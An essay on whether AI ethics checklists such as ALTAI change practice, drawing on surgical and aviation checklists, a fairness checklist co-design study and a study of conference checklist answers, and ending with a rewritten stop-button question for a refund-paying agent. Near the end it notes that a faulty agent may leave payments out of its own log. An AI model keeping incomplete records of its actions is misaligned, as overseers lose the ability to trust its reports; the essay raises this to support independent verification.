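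The results for individual hospitals give the best hint of how the checklist worked. In one, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, so the change in practice plausibly reduced harm. Another hospital carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of its patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, but its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the new team briefings helped, or something unrelated improved at the same time. We can't tell which from a before-and-after comparison.

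For the refund shop, the lesson is mainly about how to adopt a checklist. A manager who orders every team to complete ALTAI by Friday is repeating Ontario's approach. Following the eight hospitals' approach would mean first measuring the shop's faults, then showing the clerks where the weaknesses are and giving someone time to follow up.

### Why surgery is an imperfect guide

Surgeons repeat known procedures, and much of their checklist consists of steps that everyone agrees on, such as counting sponges. Many questions about AI are still open, so practitioners can't simply tick off an item like "Is this the right degree of human control?"

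*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) suggests that structural engineering is a better model for AI. Engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed a building's risks, many of which nobody knows in advance. There is little research on whether those checklists work, and the evidence is weaker than for the other fields compared with AI. Buildings take years to finish and few are alike, so researchers mostly rely on simulations.

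After several airliner crashes in the 1980s that involved misused checklists, researchers found that aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists and that airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots missed critical actions because they skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several items together. A team using ALTAI is in a similar position because it receives a general list written by people who have never seen its system.

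Harm from AI is also harder to measure. A hospital can record hundreds of operations in three months, while a shop may have one serious fault in several years. Suppose one shop in ten has a serious fault each year, and a checklist halves that risk. A trial would have to follow about 430 shops with the checklist and 430 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A supplier with a thousand customers could run such a trial, but it might not want to publish a disappointing result.

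Some items on AI checklists are similar to those in surgery, however. Whether an agent should pay refunds at all is an open question, but pressing its stop button once a month and counting the payments that follow is a routine procedure. Checklist writers can borrow more from surgery for procedures like this than for questions about values.

### What practitioners wanted in 2020

Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews, then ran workshops where participants marked items as easy or difficult and suggested changes. The study predates today's AI agents and didn't test whether the checklist changed any product, so it is most useful as an account of what developers hoped for and feared.

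At the time, fairness work depended largely on individuals who cared about it. They risked a reputation for slowing everyone down, and some worried about their careers. One participant said, "I get paid to go fast." Several compared a good checklist to a "big red button" in software security because it would let anyone hold up a release without becoming known as a troublemaker. Accessibility offered some precedent. One participant recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but that by 2020 such problems held up a release.

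Making concerns easier to raise is one of the more plausible ways a checklist could change what people build. An engineer at the shop who worries about the retry timer may find it easier to say "we can't answer question 6" than "I think we should delay the launch." But this depends on management accepting the delay. Madaio and colleagues conclude that a checklist isn't enough without support from the organisation's culture.

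Participants also wanted checklist items to fit into existing pauses in their work, such as design reviews. They thought checking fairness after release would be especially difficult. Their teams already monitored speed, revenue and the number of users, but usually not fairness, even when they had assessed it before release.

### What researchers write when they have to fill in a checklist

The largest recent study covers research papers rather than deployed systems. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a major language technology conference. Authors had to answer 23 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", citing the relevant section of the paper for each "yes" and explaining each "no".

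Many authors made little effort. In the conference's main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were blank or at most ten words long. By Jinnath and Zhao's count, 53% of authors dismissed the possible risks of their work. Answers also contradicted each other in 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, or 15.5%, although the paper's abstract gives 6%. An author might say that the project had used no data or software, then say that the paper documented them.

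These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Jinnath and Zhao judged explanations by their length, and "The data was already public" can be a complete answer in five words. They also had no comparable papers written without a checklist, so they can't show that the checklist had no effect. Even fewer authors might have discussed risks without one.

Authors answered "yes" much more often to questions about experiments and data than to those about risks or the treatment of human participants. They also gave adequate explanations for "no" answers more often on questions about experiments than on other questions. An author who has run an experiment already knows the settings and the number of runs and only has to write them down, whereas a question about possible risks requires new thinking, often just before a deadline. Checklist writers can use this by asking for facts where they are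 available.

Incentives also affect how people answer checklists. An earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which Jinnath and Zhao discuss, found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Some authors had given the same answer to every question. Better papers may simply have earned more "yes" answers, but an organization that approves a launch only when every answer is "yes" should expect its teams to find ways to give that answer.

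Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum length for explanations, automatic checks for contradictions, and closer review of the answers on risk. The automatic checks would be useful and take little effort, but a minimum length would probably just make empty answers longer.

### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism of checklists is that they encourage box-ticking. *Ethics is not a 15-minute box-ticking exercise*, from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, warns that they can reward people for fitting the boxes rather than thinking critically, and that ticking the boxes is often separate from development. Madaio and colleagues heard the same worry from a participant who had seen people complete a software security checklist and wrongly conclude that they were safe.

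*Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2026) defends checklists as a structural tool that doesn't replace ethical reflection. Its checklist has open-ended questions and requires users to select the concerns that matter most, which is difficult to do without thinking. This is a good defence of a checklist in a classroom, where a trainer is present and no product launch depends on the answers. It is less persuasive for a team that fills in a form alone because a customer or manager demands it.

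Aucouturier and Grinbaum's letter replies to Kinoshita, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Broadening Ethical and Social Perspectives for AI in Healthcare* raises the different problem of how an ethics committee, which has to reach a decision, should compare answers that don't reduce to "yes" or "no". Kinoshita and colleagues point to an attempt to measure people's ethical concerns about AI numerically. Aucouturier and Grinbaum answer that a score might help a group to agree but must never be the final word, because ethical judgement requires dialogue.

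Both sides are partly right, because they are considering different questions. A score for "respect for autonomy" hides the disagreement behind it, much as ALTAI's charts did when four assessors rated the same system. But the number of payments that go out after someone presses stop can be measured, and doesn't need a long discussion.

Zhou and Chen also criticise ALTAI for relying mostly on yes-or-no questions, and propose borrowing the *assurance case* from aviation and other safety-critical fields. An assurance case consists of a claim, an argument for it and evidence supporting the argument. The shop might claim that its overseer can halt the agent before any money becomes unrecoverable. It could argue that the reaction time is under 30 minutes, and provide records of its timed drills as evidence. Zhou and Chen want experts or regulators to validate the evidence. Their demonstration,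 on software that shortlists job applicants, shows that a team can build such a case but not that the software became safer.

A related objection is that self-assessment has no outside check. Even where reviewers exist, the answers can be impractical to verify. One conference checklist contained more than 40 references to fewer than five sections of the paper, so a reviewer would have had to search the same pages repeatedly. A small shop can't afford to hire an outside assessor for every update, but it can give answers that an outsider, such as its accountant, could check in a few minutes.

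A more basic weakness is that no fixed list covers every context. Prégent and Grinbaum point out that a surveillance camera raises different problems in a prison, an airport and a school, so they keep their own checklist deliberately incomplete and expect users to adapt it. General-purpose tools can lack the relevance and detail that people need, so *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist. To keep a team from dropping the questions it would fail, an organization could let anyone add questions but require someone outside the team to approve deletions.

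The hardest criticism to answer is that checklists seldom specify what is good enough. Langer and colleagues note that one could add requirements on human oversight almost endlessly, such as particular skills for the overseer or a maximum shift length. Without clear standards, small firms with no compliance department may not know whether they have done enough, and some may avoid using AI for that reason. But participants in Madaio and colleagues' study expected teams to game thresholds, so the fairness checklist contains none.

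This dilemma is milder for stopping an agent, because the threshold often follows from how the system works. If the shop can cancel payments for only 30 minutes, a 40-minute response is too slow, whether or not a regulator has set a limit. The shop would gain nothing by gaming that limit, because it would still lose the money.

### One question rewritten

ALTAI asks whether the team ensured a stop button or a procedure to safely abort an operation. The shop can truthfully answer "yes" if it installed a button two years ago and has never touched it. A better version would be:

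> Who last pressed the stop control on the live system, and when? How long afterwards did the system take its last action? What was still running, and what record shows this?

Suppose the shop gives these answers:

| Part of the question | The shop's answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Who pressed it? | A night clerk, without help from an engineer | The control works for someone who may need it |
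| When was the last test? | 12 November; the agent gained a new payment tool on 20 November | The test is out of date |
| How long did it take? | The last payment left 95 seconds after the press | About two payments got out, so the block acts too late |
| What was still running? | The retry timer, set to resend failed payments at midnight | The stop is incomplete |
| What is the evidence? | The bank's list of payments and the server's list of running programs | An outsider can check the answers |

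People would have answered "yes" to the old question, and that answer would have revealed none of these three problems. The new one also allows the answer "nobody has ever pressed it", which is embarrassing but shows the reader what to do next. The record should come from the bank and the server, because a faulty agent may leave payments out of its own log.

The shop can find out whether the question changes the system by adding a line for what it altered after the previous test and comparing the figures each month. If the figure falls from 95 seconds to two and the retry timer disappears from the list, the checklist has at least led to a repair. If the same timer appears three months in a row, the team is noticing the problem without fixing it.

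A team can still make the result look better than it is, for example by warning the clerk beforehand or testing at a quiet moment when no payment is due, so the answer should state how busy the system was and who knew about the test. If a program finishes before anyone could stop it, the team should instead explain what limits the harm from a wrong result and when someone last tested that limit.
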